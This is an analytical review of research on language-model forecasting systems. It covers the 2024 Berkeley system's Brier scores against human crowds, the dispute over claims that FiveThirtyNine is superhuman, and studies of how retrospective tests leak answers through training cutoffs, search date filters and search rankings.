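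Suppose the six forecasts are 0.20, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.75. The median is 0.675, and 0.20 is the furthest from it. Its weight falls to 5/60, and the weight of each other forecast rises to 11/60. The weighted average is 0.64, compared with 0.60 for a plain average.

The averaging method hardly mattered. On the validation questions, the trimmed mean had a Brier score of 0.1649, the median 0.1651, the geometric mean 0.1655 and the plain mean 0.1656. The researchers also tried asking GPT-4-1106-Preview to combine all six answers into one forecast. This scored 0.1691, worse than the 0.1676 that the individual forecasts scored on average.

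Even the best method of combining the six forecasts improved on the average single forecast by less than 0.003, because the forecasts were much alike. As with a human crowd, the plain mean's gain over its members equals the variance of their forecasts. Here the gain is 0.1676 − 0.1656 = 0.0020, which means a typical spread of only about 4.5 percentage points. All six forecasts come from versions of GPT-4 that have read the same 15 summaries, so they tend to make the same mistakes. People on a forecasting platform find their own information, so their errors vary more and cancel out more when averaged.

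### Choosing the settings

The researchers chose most of the settings by testing options on the 840 validation questions. They tuned one stage at a time and fixed the best option before moving on to the next. While they tested a stage, they picked options for the later stages at random.

To choose prompts for writing search queries, the team compared six by the average relevance of the articles found. The two best averaged 3.09 and 3.08 on the six-point scale, and the others scored below 3.04. These differences are small, but the top two prompts produced queries with little overlap, which was a good reason to use both. Of five prompts for summarizing articles, the best led to a Brier score of 0.193 and the next best to 0.201. The team then tried giving the forecasting model 5, 10, 15, 20 or 30 summaries, ordered by relevance or by date. Fifteen ordered by relevance did best, with a Brier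 score of 0.177, and twenty did about as well.

The last stage compared 15 scratchpad prompts, and the final system uses the best three, which scored 0.167, 0.170 and 0.174. GPT-4-1106-Preview scored 0.01 to 0.03 better than Claude 2.1 throughout, so the final system doesn't use Claude to make forecasts, though Claude helped write the training examples. The researchers tried standard methods of adjusting the final probabilities, but these didn't improve calibration.

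The validation scores from these trials look better than they should for two reasons. The best of 15 prompts on one set of questions probably benefited from some luck, and it will usually do a little worse on new questions. The validation questions had also resolved before June 2023, so GPT-4-1106-Preview may have remembered some of the answers. A prompt that was good at drawing out those memories would have scored higher without being better at real forecasting.

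The researchers also broke their own rule about dates in the trials. To save time, they ran each validation question at a single simulated date, halfway between the day it opened and the day it resolved. This ties the date to the outcome, which they avoided in the test. The effect is probably small, because the trials chose only among prompts and a few other settings, and choosing a prompt gives little opportunity to exploit the pattern. The flaw could have led the team to choose slightly worse settings, but it couldn't have given the system any answers in the final test, which used the five dates from the formula.

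## How the 2024 system compared with the crowd

On the 914 test questions, the Berkeley system had an average Brier score of 0.179, and the crowd had 0.149. The system's forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 71.5% of cases, compared with 77.0% for the crowd. Among language models without news or fine-tuning, GPT-4-1106-Preview had the best Brier score, 0.208.

Forecasting 50% on every question gives a Brier score of 0.25. The crowd improves on that by 0.101, and the system improves on it by 0.071, about 70% as much as the crowd. GPT-4-1106-Preview, the best unaided model, improves on it by 0.042, about 42% as much as the crowd. The system therefore closed almost half of the gap between that model and the crowd.

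These percentages are smaller when measured from a stronger baseline. Only 38% of the test questions resolved Yes, so a forecaster who knows nothing about the events can do better than by always answering 50%. Halawi and colleagues calculated that giving every question a 37% chance would score 0.234, and that giving each question its platform's usual rate of Yes answers would score 0.22. Measured from 0.22, the system covers 58% of the distance to the crowd, and GPT-4-1106-Preview alone covers only 17%.

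Both main scores have a standard error of 0.003, which estimates how much they would vary with a different sample of questions. Halawi and colleagues warn that this is probably too low, because the calculation treats every forecast as independent, even though the system forecasts each question on up to five dates. For example, the test had only four INFER questions, on which the system was right 60.0% of the time and the crowd 53.3%, which works out to 9 and 8 correct forecasts out of 15. The published standard errors of 13 points are what 15 independent forecasts would give.

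The test had roughly 3,900 forecasts on 914 questions. If forecasts on the same question were always right or wrong together, the true standard errors would be about twice the published ones. With errors that large, the crowd's lead of 0.030 would still be statistically significant, but some of the paper's smaller differences would not.

### Accuracy on this test and on Autocast

Halawi and colleagues point out that their system's 71.5% accuracy beats the 65.4% of the original Autocast models and the 67.9% of AutoCast++. They consider their questions harder because the crowd's accuracy was 77.0% on their test and 92.8% on Autocast.

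The two tests are not directly comparable. Always answering No would have been right half the time on Autocast and about 62% of the time on the 2024 test. The Autocast crowd figure also uses only the last forecast on each question, so the crowd's lower accuracy in 2024 could come from including earlier forecasts as much as from harder questions. Autocast, unlike the 2024 test, had no questions from prediction markets.

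It is fairer to measure each system from the best score possible without any knowledge. On Autocast, that baseline is 50%, and the original models closed 36% of the gap between it and the crowd's accuracy, while AutoCast++ closed 42%. The 2024 system closed 63% of the gap between a 62% baseline and the crowd's 77%. This suggests real progress, though the adjustment is rough and does not account for the difference in dates.

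Replying to readers of their forum post about the paper, Halawi and colleagues said that accuracy is not a standard measure and that they reported it mainly to compare with earlier work. Accuracy also makes a cautious system look better than it is, because it ignores how confident each forecast is.

### Results by platform and topic

The system trailed the crowd on every platform except INFER.

| Platform | Test questions | System's Brier score | Crowd's Brier score | System's accuracy | Crowd's accuracy |
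|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 275 | 0.134 | 0.104 | 80.3% | 86.6% |
| Good Judgment Open | 38 | 0.193 | 0.157 | 67.9% | 72.6% |
| INFER | 4 | 0.247 | 0.310 | 60.0% | 53.3% |
| Polymarket | 300 | 0.172 | 0.127 | 73.6% | 79.9% |
| Manifold | 297 | 0.219 | 0.200 | 63.6% | 67.9% |

The system's score came closest to the crowd's on Manifold, but only because the crowd did poorly there. The system covered 79% of the distance from 0.25 to the crowd's score on Metaculus, which had the strongest crowd, and 61% to 63% on Good Judgment Open, Polymarket and Manifold. It may have done best on Metaculus because questions there depend more on events that newspapers cover, though Halawi and colleagues did not test this.

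The next table adds the scores of GPT-4-1106-Preview without news, which Halawi and colleagues report separately.

| Topic | GPT-4-1106-Preview alone | System | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare and biology | 0.122 | 0.074 | 0.063 |
| Science and technology | 0.178 | 0.143 | 0.114 |
| Politics and governance | 0.218 | 0.172 | 0.145 |
| Security and defense | 0.207 | 0.174 | 0.129 |
| Education and research | 0.394 | 0.163 | 0.129 |
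| Sports | 0.177 | 0.175 | 0.171 |
| Economics and business | 0.244 | 0.198 | 0.147 |
| Arts and recreation | 0.240 | 0.221 | 0.146 |

Halawi and colleagues single out sports as a topic where the system nearly matches the crowd, but the system added very little there. Even without any articles, GPT-4-1106-Preview trailed the crowd by only 0.006 on sports. In economics and politics, the system improved on the unaided model by about 0.046 but still finished well behind the crowd.

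The paper cautions against strong conclusions about single topics, because the samples are small and the differences could be noise. The system was more accurate than the crowd in two topics, each by a single forecast. It got 30 of 32 right in health, against the crowd's 29, and 29 of 36 in education, against 28. The paper also says that the system falls far behind on environment and energy, but neither version includes its score for that topic.

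### Which parts did the most work

To find out what each part contributed, the researchers removed parts of the system and ran the test again, a procedure known as ablation.

| Version | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.179 | 71.5% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4-0613 only | 0.182 | 70.7% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 only | 0.183 | 71.5% |
| GPT-4-1106-Preview only, no fine-tuning | 0.186 | 70.6% |
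| GPT-4-1106-Preview only, no fine-tuning or news | 0.206 | 66.6% |

News articles accounted for roughly 70% of the system's gain over the unaided model, fine-tuning for a quarter, and prompting and averaging for the rest. Dropping the fine-tuned model worsened the score by 0.007, and then removing the articles worsened it by another 0.020. The remaining system, which used well-chosen prompts and averaged several answers, scored 0.206, hardly better than the 0.208 from a single simple prompt.

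The split between the two effects depends somewhat on the order of removal. The researchers never ran the fine-tuned model without articles, so the results don't show whether fine-tuning would have made up for some of the missing news. Halawi and colleagues call the smaller effect, 0.007, a "significant boost", which is a strong phrase for a difference of only two or three times the published standard errors.

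The most surprising result came from GPT-3.5, a much weaker model. Without news, it scored between 0.237 and 0.274, depending on the version and prompt. After the researchers fine-tuned it on all 13,253 selected examples, more than twice as many as GPT-4-0613 received, it scored 0.183, slightly better than GPT-4-1106-Preview did without fine-tuning when given the same kind of articles. They take this as evidence that the system does not depend entirely on a powerful model. The result also fits the possibility that fine-tuning mostly taught the models to guess what a crowd would say, which a weaker model could learn too.

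### Forecasting only on chosen questions

Halawi and colleagues also claim that the system beats the crowd when it can choose when to forecast. They argue that this is a natural setting because people on forecasting platforms also pick questions they know about and decide when to answer them.

The researchers found three strengths of the system on the validation questions. It did better than the crowd when the crowd was unsure, giving a probability between 30% and 70%, and on the first three of the five simulated dates. It also did better when the search found many relevant articles. The researchers then checked each condition on the test questions.

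| Condition | Share of forecasts | System's Brier score | Crowd's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.179 | 0.149 |
| Crowd between 30% and 70% | 51% | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| First three dates | 66% | 0.186 | 0.162 |
| At least five relevant articles | 84% | 0.175 | 0.142 |
| All three conditions | 22% | 0.240 | 0.247 |

(For the first three dates, the paper's text gives the share as 66% and its table gives 84%. The lower figure fits better with three dates out of five.)

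On questions where the crowd was unsure, the system's lead almost vanished between validation and test. The system scored 0.199 on the validation questions and the crowd scored 0.246, a lead of 0.047. On the test questions the lead was 0.002, less than one standard error. The lead shrank because the system got much worse; the crowd did about equally well on both sets. A likely cause is that the system remembered validation outcomes, since GPT-4-1106-Preview's training data covered many of them, and remembering an outcome helps most when the crowd is unsure.

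The system still trailed the crowd by 0.024 on the early dates, so they helped less than the validation results had suggested. This implies a gap of about 0.04 on the last two dates. Readers of the forum post noted that some platforms give a forecast more weight the longer it stands, which would make the late dates count for more. Halawi and colleagues answered that such a weighting should narrow the gap. But in their own results the crowd improved faster than the system as questions neared their end, which suggests the weighting would widen it.

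Counting only forecasts with at least five articles did not narrow the gap to the crowd on the test questions. The gap was 0.033, slightly wider than across all forecasts. Most forecasts met this condition, so it could not have changed the result much. The paper acknowledges that the gap did not shrink, but the forum post says that all the strengths the researchers had found hold on the test set.

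When all three conditions held, the system scored 0.240 and the crowd 0.247, with accuracy of 58.0% against 54.2%. Halawi and colleagues write that the system beats the crowd "significantly", by more than 1.5 standard errors on both measures. Researchers usually require about two standard errors before they call a difference significant, because chance alone produces a gap of 1.5 or more, in either direction, about 13% of the time. The published errors are probably too small here too, since the roughly 860 forecasts cover only about 390 questions. A question-by-question test of the difference could have given a firmer answer, but Halawi and colleagues report none.

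The system beat the crowd on these questions, but both did badly. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, only 0.003 worse than the crowd.

One of the conditions, that the crowd is unsure, also depends on the crowd's own forecast, so the system can't apply the rule to a question that nobody has forecast. Where a crowd forecast exists, the rule helps little. A user who followed the crowd and switched to the system only when all three conditions held would gain 0.007 on 22% of forecasts, or about 0.0015 overall.

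### Why the system trailed when the crowd was sure

The crowd gained most of its lead on questions where it was nearly certain. The system rarely gave probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and Halawi and colleagues suspect that safety training taught the underlying models to hedge.

One example is the question of whether Kevin McCarthy, who had recently lost the speakership of the US House of Representatives, would resign from the House by November 30, 2023. On the last day, the system's search found articles from November 30 stating that he had made no announcement. The crowd's forecast had fallen to 1%, but the fine-tuned model answered 20%. He did not resign by the deadline, so the model scored 0.04 and the crowd 0.0001.

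One reader of the forum post argued that this was a reasoning error rather than hedging, because the model had failed to understand that the deadline was hours away. He added that a well-calibrated system already gives its best estimate from what it knows, so it cannot be hedging. Halawi and colleagues replied that the models avoid extreme values even when the evidence supports them. They said this need not harm calibration, which only compares forecasts of similar size with how often the events happen. They agreed that hand-picked examples are weak evidence.

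The system probably could not reliably tell nearly certain events from merely probable ones. If it had only pulled every probability toward 50%, a correction that stretched the probabilities back out would have improved its scores. The researchers tried standard corrections of this kind on the validation set, and none helped.

In the February version of the paper, Halawi and colleagues offered further evidence for hedging. They wrote that where the crowd was within five points of 0% or 100%, the system's accuracy was 7% higher but its Brier score was 0.04 worse. It is unclear what the accuracy was being compared with. It could hardly be the crowd's, since a well-calibrated crowd should be right about 97% of the time at that level of confidence. The conference version leaves the sentence out and calls hedging only a possible cause.

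Hedging also can't explain the system's confident mistakes. One question was whether the film *Barbie* would earn at least twice as much as *Oppenheimer* on its opening weekend. The articles contained projections that *Barbie* would do very well, and the fine-tuned model treated them as reported earnings and answered 95%. The crowd's forecast was 73%. The correct answer was No, which gave the model a Brier score of 0.90 and the crowd 0.53.

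Another reader suggested a logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened and penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event happens after the crowd gave it 1% and the system gave it 10%, the Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.81, but the logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 2.3. A cautious system would probably compare better under this rule. The researchers promised to add such scores, but the main results in the conference version still use Brier scores and accuracy.

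Halawi and colleagues report that the system is nearly as well calibrated as the crowd, with a calibration error of 0.42 against 0.38. Errors that large would mean that stated probabilities were typically about 40 percentage points away from how often the events happened, but the charts show much smaller gaps and better support the claim of good calibration. The two figures are close to the square roots of the Brier scores (0.423 and 0.386), so they may be overall errors reported as calibration errors by mistake.

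### Combining the system with the crowd

Averaging a weaker forecaster's predictions with a stronger one's can improve on both if the two make different mistakes. The researchers averaged the system's forecast with the crowd's, giving the crowd four times as much weight, a ratio they had chosen on the validation questions. The average improved on the crowd alone, with a score of 0.146 instead of 0.149 and accuracy of 77.8% instead of 77.0%.

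How much a blend gains depends on how often the two forecasters disagree. If the system's share of the weight is v, then

blend's score = (1 − v) × crowd's score + v × system's score − v(1 − v) × D

where D is the average squared difference between the two forecasts. With v = 0.2, the first two terms add up to 0.155. The blend scored 0.009 less, so D is about 0.056, and the system and the crowd typically differed by about 24 percentage points. This is a large disagreement for a model whose fine-tuning targets were all within 7.5 points of the crowd's forecasts.

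The same number shows that the system's forecasts contained information that the crowd's did not. If the crowd had already taken account of everything behind the system's forecasts, the system would have trailed by the full average squared difference between the two, 0.056. It trailed by 0.030. The system may have found useful articles that forecasters missed, or the crowd may have been slow to update. Leaked outcomes would produce the same pattern, though, so the strength of this evidence depends on how well the test prevented leakage.

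The gain of 0.003 is the size of one standard error, and the authors do not test it separately. They do show that it depends on the news. When they blended the crowd with GPT-4-1106-Preview without any articles, the result was 0.150, slightly worse than the crowd alone. (One caption in the February version gives the crowd's score as 0.146, which would erase the gain, but the paper uses 0.149 everywhere else.)

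In the forum discussion, the researchers suggested that the blend works partly by making forecasts more extreme for very unlikely events. Averaging lowers the system's cautious forecasts for these events, which explains why the blend beats the system, but it raises the crowd's forecasts, so the suggestion doesn't explain why the blend also beats the crowd. A reader with experience of such combinations proposed treating the system as one very skilled forecaster among many, so that its weight would fall as more people answered a question. This approach had worked best in his own research.

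### The dispute over "approaching human-level"

In March 2024 the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the abstract of Halawi and colleagues' paper, and one commenter there wrote that it was no surprise that language models "can match us". FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting tools, quoted this comment in September 2024 in a post criticizing four papers for claims about AI forecasting that it considered misleading. The company had a commercial reason to find fault with the papers, and it disclosed at the start of the post that simple systems with superhuman accuracy would make much of its own work obsolete.

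FutureSearch called the Berkeley paper high quality and "by far the best" of the four papers it reviewed, and praised its serious method and its search system. But it objected to the title and abstract. Halawi and colleagues say that GPT-4 and Claude 2 beat the 50% baseline "by a large margin (> .02)", yet they describe their own system as near human performance when it trails the crowd by 0.03. FutureSearch argued that they could just as well have written that a large margin remains between the system and the crowd.

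The numerical point is sound, and the comparison may understate it. An unskilled forecaster can improve on the 50% baseline by 0.03 just by learning how often questions on each platform resolve Yes, while improving a score of 0.179 by the same amount takes knowledge of the events themselves.

A gap of 0.030 is about as large as the gaps between human groups that researchers treat as clearly different in skill. FutureSearch cites figures from Philip Tetlock's research in which the combined forecasts of superforecasters scored 0.146 and those of all participants on Good Judgment Open scored 0.195, a gap of 0.049. In Karger and colleagues' comparison, superforecasters beat the general public by 0.025. These tests used different questions, so the gaps are only roughly comparable.

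Part of FutureSearch's criticism seems to rest on a misreading. FutureSearch called the system's search weak because an example in the paper "just ends up finding links to Youtube and random users' Tweets". The example is a sample from the question dataset, and its links come from the question's Metaculus page rather than the system's news search.

FutureSearch also proposed defining a human-level system as one that does as well as the crowd on a large number of randomly chosen questions from a good forecasting platform. One reader objected that this was too demanding, since the crowd beats nearly every individual in it. FutureSearch answered that a few people perform at about that level, and that the papers had used the crowd as their benchmark. The 2024 system was not human-level by this definition. Results on questions chosen for the crowd's uncertainty would not count either, because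 the questions would no longer be random.

The two sides disagreed less about how AI compared with individual forecasters than their wording suggests. FutureSearch thought that AI systems in 2024 could already be better than average or even experienced forecasters, but considered it very unlikely that any came close to the crowd or to the top 2% of forecasters on Metaculus. It relied partly on its own preliminary tests, which it admitted were not rigorous enough for a paper.

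Halawi and colleagues made a similar concession in the checklist that the NeurIPS conference requires with each paper, writing that their result "does not yet supersede the forecasts available on prediction markets." In February 2024, their abstract had stated that the system nears the crowd "and in some settings surpasses it." The abstract on the conference's website instead has "in a certain relaxed setting, surpasses it", but the printed proceedings keep the February wording.

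The new phrase is more accurate because "relaxed" indicates that the system did not have to answer every question, but it is still vague. Neither abstract mentions that the winning setting covered 22% of the forecasts, or that the system needed the crowd's forecast to determine when to answer.

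## How tests on past events leak the answer, and the FiveThirtyNine claim

Of the four papers that FutureSearch criticized, *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) made the boldest claim and had the simplest system, a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, announced the bot in September 2024. Phan and colleagues argued that it does about as well as crowds of experienced forecasters, and that "since crowds are for the most part superhuman, so is FiveThirtyNine." Their evidence was a test on past events, and critics soon doubted that the answers had been hidden from the bot.

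The Center is separate from UC Berkeley, but the two have ties. Papers that cite the bot's short technical report credit it to both the Center and Berkeley. Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center, has a Berkeley doctorate in computer science. He and Mantas Mazeika, two of the announcement's five authors, had worked on Autocast. None of the five co-wrote the 2024 Berkeley paper, though Hendrycks commented on an early draft.

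### The test on 177 questions

FiveThirtyNine runs on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The model writes search queries, reads the articles it finds and summarizes the key facts. It then lists reasons for and against the event, rates their strength, and adjusts for the tendency of news to be negative and sensational. It states a tentative probability, checks it once more and gives a final number. These steps resemble those in the Berkeley scratchpad, but the developers did not fine-tune the model.

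The developers tested the bot on 177 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. GPT-4o's stated cutoff was October 2023, and they let the bot read only articles published before a certain date. The bot was right on 87.7% of the questions, and the Metaculus crowd on 87.0%. The more elaborate Berkeley system had trailed the crowd by six points on the Metaculus questions in its 2024 test.

The bot's lead is about one question out of 177. Phan and colleagues report its score with a margin of ±1.4 points, which their announcement doesn't explain. The margin probably covers only the variation between repeated runs on the same questions, because chance alone makes an accuracy near 87% on 177 questions uncertain by about 2.5 points.

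The announcement contains no Brier scores. According to FutureSearch, the bot beat the crowd only after its developers applied post-processing, which corrects the probabilities the model produces. FutureSearch asked whether the bot would still win if the crowd's forecasts received the same correction. The question is fair because such a correction can improve human forecasts too.

Phan and colleagues conceded that the bot gives a probability even when a question makes no sense, misses events that people discuss only on X, and does poorly on questions that will resolve very soon. Its probabilities are also sometimes inconsistent. One user asked whether Iran would possess a nuclear weapon before 2030, before 2040 and before 2050, and got 35%, 30% and 30%, although extending a deadline can't make an event less likely. The developers explained that by "superhuman" they meant about as accurate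 as the crowd, not better in every respect.

### The rerun and the developers' replies

Within days, Danny Halawi, the first author of the 2024 Berkeley paper, ran the developers' code with the same models, prompts and search on 324 other questions that had opened after November 2023. The bot's Brier score was 0.195 and the crowd's was 0.141, so the bot beat a constant forecast of 50% by only about half as much as the crowd did. The gap of 0.054 was nearly twice the gap between Halawi's own system and the crowd in the Berkeley test, though the questions were different.

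Halawi thought the developers were wrong about GPT-4o's training cutoff. The model could name Mike Johnson as speaker of the US House of Representatives, although he replaced Kevin McCarthy only at the end of October 2023. Metaculus had a question on the subject. On questions that resolved in late 2023, the bot might therefore have been reproducing outcomes from its training data.

The rerun was also a retrospective test and used the same search. If leaked articles helped the bot in the original test, they probably helped it in the rerun too, so they don't explain the drop well. Remembered outcomes or an unusually favorable set of 177 questions would explain it better. The developers had published little about how they chose the questions. The rerun has its own weaknesses. Halawi reported it on X instead of in a paper, he had built a competing system, and some readers wanted someone else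 to repeat the check.

Other critics examined the articles. One sample question in the announcement was whether Israel would carry out an attack on Iran before May 1, 2024. A critic searched Google for the topic and limited the results to dates before October 2023. The top result was an article that Google dated to August 2022, but its text included updates from April 19, 2024. The publication date in the page's code was also from 2022, so a program that checked only that date would have accepted the article.

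One of the developers replied that the team had screened articles more carefully than its critics assumed. The critic then rechecked the code and confirmed that it also checks when a page was last updated, though he doubted that websites report this reliably. Hendrycks defended the superhuman claim. Metaculus staff invited the developers to enter the bot in the site's live tournament, where the outcomes aren't yet known and so can't leak, and offered to pay for its use of the model.

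### Knowledge from after the cutoff

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe ways that tests on past events can go wrong, with examples from FiveThirtyNine, the Berkeley test and their own searches. The researchers, from ETH Zurich and two institutes in Tübingen, warn testers not to assume that a model has seen nothing from after its knowledge cutoff.

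AI companies publish cutoff dates to warn users that answers about later events may be unreliable, but they don't guarantee that the training data contain nothing newer. The date may also apply only to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Later stages can include people's more recent ratings of the model's answers.

Paleka and colleagues asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023. It answered that there was no public record of a meeting, which fits its October 2023 cutoff. When the researchers added an instruction stating that the cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered November 15, in San Francisco. They caution that newspapers had discussed a possible visit in October, so the model could have guessed the date. Even so, rewording a prompt may produce the right answer from a model that first reported no record of an event.

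A model can also get information from the hidden instructions that a company adds to every conversation. The instructions in Anthropic's Claude app reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump had taken office in January 2025, two months after the model's cutoff.

The safest fix is to use only questions from after a model's release, since companies rarely change a released model's training. Paleka and colleagues think a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff might be enough in practice. Either fix shortens the period available for test questions, which is already shrinking because companies now release models sooner after the cutoff and replace them faster. A shorter period leaves fewer questions to test on, and all of them must resolve quickly.

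A short period also makes luck matter more, because many questions may depend on the same event. A bot forecasting the politics of 2025 from September 2024 could assume that one candidate would win the presidential election. If that guess was right, most of its other forecasts would look impressive.

Paleka and colleagues show the effect with a hidden coin toss. Each question in a test has a two-thirds chance of resolving Yes if the coin lands heads and a one-third chance if it lands tails. A calibrated forecaster answers 50% to everything and expects a Brier score of 0.25 either way. A gambler who assumes heads and always answers two-thirds expects 0.222 if she is right and 0.333 if she is wrong. (The original example uses the logarithmic score, which ranks them the same way.) The gambler's average of 0.278 is worse, but she wins half the time. If another gambler assumes tails, the calibrated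 forecaster will almost never come first in a long test. The best result among many bots on one set of questions is therefore probably partly luck.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

If developers could make a model ignore everything it learned after a certain date, they could keep testing it on older questions. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested this idea on nine models, three of which had special training in reasoning. The researchers used 470 resolved binary questions from Metaculus tournaments between 2023 and 2025. They told each model to use only knowledge from before a date that preceded all the outcomes, ran every question three times and averaged the answers.

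If the instruction worked, a model would forecast events before its real cutoff no more accurately than events after it, because it would be equally ignorant of both. The researchers concluded that the instruction fails. Their comparison assumes that the earlier and later questions are about equally hard, and they spread the questions over six subject areas to keep the mix balanced.

The result is unsurprising, because an instruction doesn't remove information from the model. A model trained on text about an outcome can give more weight to the arguments for it without stating that it happened, so developers can't rule out the problem by reading the model's reasoning.

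### Pages that change after publication

A model whose training data doesn't include an outcome can still find it through search. Paleka and colleagues found that the date limits in Google and other search engines are unreliable. Websites update pages without changing the publication date, and comments, advertisements and sidebars show current material next to old text. Sometimes the search engine has no record of when a page first appeared. They searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January through September of that year. The search still returned a page dated January 14 that highlighted the prize.

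FiveThirtyNine filters out articles that obviously contain information from after the chosen date. Some leaks will get past the filter, and discarding articles can itself make a bot look more accurate than it is. Suppose an article originally gave good reasons to expect the wrong outcome, and its publisher later added the result. A person forecasting at the time would have read the misleading version, but the filter removes the article, so the bot never sees the arguments that might have misled it.

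### Search rankings that reflect later events

Search engines can also leak information through old pages that nobody has changed. When someone limits a Google search to 2022, Google still ranks the results with its current software, which reflects what has become important since. The writer Gwern Branwen raised this problem in the discussion of FiveThirtyNine. If Israel attacked Iran, for example, older articles that predicted an attack will probably attract more readers and rank higher than articles that argued the opposite. A bot that reads the top results will then lean toward the right answer, even though every article was written before the attack.

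Paleka and colleagues collected searches that seem to show this effect:

- "jan 6", limited to before 2020, brought up pages about US politics, including one on how the Electoral College works. The date had no special link to the subject until the attack on the Capitol in 2021.
- "wuhan", limited to before December 2018, gave prominence to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous during the COVID-19 pandemic.
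- "October 7", limited to before 2022, mostly returned articles about conflict in the Middle East. "June 18", the date of the Battle of Waterloo, returned nothing about the battle.

They describe these examples as strong hints rather than proof, because nobody can see what the same search would have returned at the time. The effect is hard to remove. Developers could use a plain keyword search, which doesn't draw on later events, or older ranking models, but both would probably find worse articles.

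### How often date-limited searches leak

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often such leaks happen on two search engines. They took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus tournaments and had a language model write 10 to 20 search queries for each. They collected about 100 pages per question from Google, limited to dates before the question opened, and repeated the process with DuckDuckGo.

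OpenAI's model gpt-oss-120b rated each page for information from after the question opened. A rating of 0 meant the page contained nothing relevant, 2 a weak hint, 3 a major clue and 4 the answer itself.

| Measure | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 393 | 389 |
| Pages collected | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Pages with later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least a weak hint on some page | 94.1% | 96.1% |
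| Questions with at least a major clue on some page | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with a page that gave the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Some leaks came from updated pages or sidebars. For the question of whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, the search found a 2016 article whose text did not reveal the answer, but its list of related articles mentioned a launch in December 2023. Other pages had wrong dates. One gave 2020 as the date of its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, so a check of update dates, like the one in FiveThirtyNine's code, would not have excluded it.

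A page can also reveal the answer by what it leaves out. A search on whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024 returned a timeline of the two countries' conflicts from 1951 to 2025. The timeline listed no war, so a reader could infer that the answer was No.

El Lahib and colleagues then measured how much forecasts improve with leaked pages. They used 93 binary questions from 2025, after gpt-oss-120b's cutoff, for which Google had returned at least one page with the answer. The model forecast each question with different groups of pages.

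| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| Only pages with no leak | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Weak hints, major clues and answers | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Major clues and answers | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Only pages with the answer | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

With about five leaked pages per question, the model's score improved from 0.242 to 0.108. If the 41% of questions with an answer on some page improved by the same 0.134, and the rest not at all, the overall score would improve by roughly 0.055. Halawi's system trailed the crowd by 0.030, so an undetected leak of this size could make a system that is clearly worse than the crowd look better.

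A real test would probably show a smaller effect. El Lahib and colleagues chose questions whose answers were known to be on some page, then gave the model only leaked pages. In practice, a system has to find those few pages among about a hundred. The ratings are also imperfect, matching human ratings on 76.1% of the 134 pages the team checked by hand. The same model rated the pages and made the forecasts, so the same misreading could affect both. The rating prompt also included the correct answer, which may have made the model more likely to see a hint.

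The leak-free pages improved the score by only 0.002, while articles improved the Berkeley system's score by 0.020. Leaks may explain part of the Berkeley gain, but the difference could also come from when the pages were published. El Lahib and colleagues allowed only pages from before a question opened, and the question's background text usually covers that news already. The Berkeley system could also read articles published while the question was open, when most of the useful news appears.

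### Questions that reveal their own answers

A question can give away its answer just by being in the test. Paleka and colleagues compare this to a visitor from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. If the visitor already knows the answer, it must be Yes, because a No couldn't be confirmed until 2040. Similarly, suppose someone in 2021 asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a tester in 2025 could include the question only because she had already died.

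Tests on past events can leak the answer because testers keep only questions that have resolved. A question about whether something will happen by a deadline rarely resolves early unless the answer is Yes, so if the deadline is still in the future when the test is made, the answer is nearly always Yes. In one dataset that Paleka and colleagues examined, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for this reason. They propose keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

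Questions written afterward from news reports have a worse problem, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One dataset includes a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on such questions without giving it any articles, and it answered over 80% of the binary ones correctly, where guessing gets 50%. On questions from Metaculus and Manifold, the same method reached only 55% and 59%. Some of that small advantage over guessing may be legitimate, since a forecaster should know which kinds of events are rare.

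Another weakness of question sets taken from forecasting platforms is that the crowd's forecasts are public, so they can end up in a model's training data or search results. On Manifold, for example, people have been betting since May 2023 on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A bot that finds and repeats the market's price will match the crowd without doing any forecasting. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving bots the crowd's forecast and measuring how much they improve on it.

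### What the 2024 Berkeley test prevented

Halawi and colleagues took more precautions than the developers of FiveThirtyNine. Every test question opened at least a month after the newer GPT-4 model's April 2023 cutoff, and the simulated forecast dates did not depend on when a question resolved. OpenAI released the older model, GPT-4-0613, in June 2023, so it cannot have learned many of the outcomes in its original training.

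OpenAI released GPT-4-1106-Preview in November 2023, after some of the test questions had resolved, so Halawi and colleagues checked whether it could answer questions about events after its cutoff. They asked it and a version of GPT-3.5 about 20 major events from June to September 2023. (One of these, the Turkish presidential election, took place in May, which was also after the cutoff.) For all 20, the models either replied that they didn't know or made up an answer. For comparison, GPT-4-1106-Preview correctly answered all 20 questions about events from around the end of 2022.

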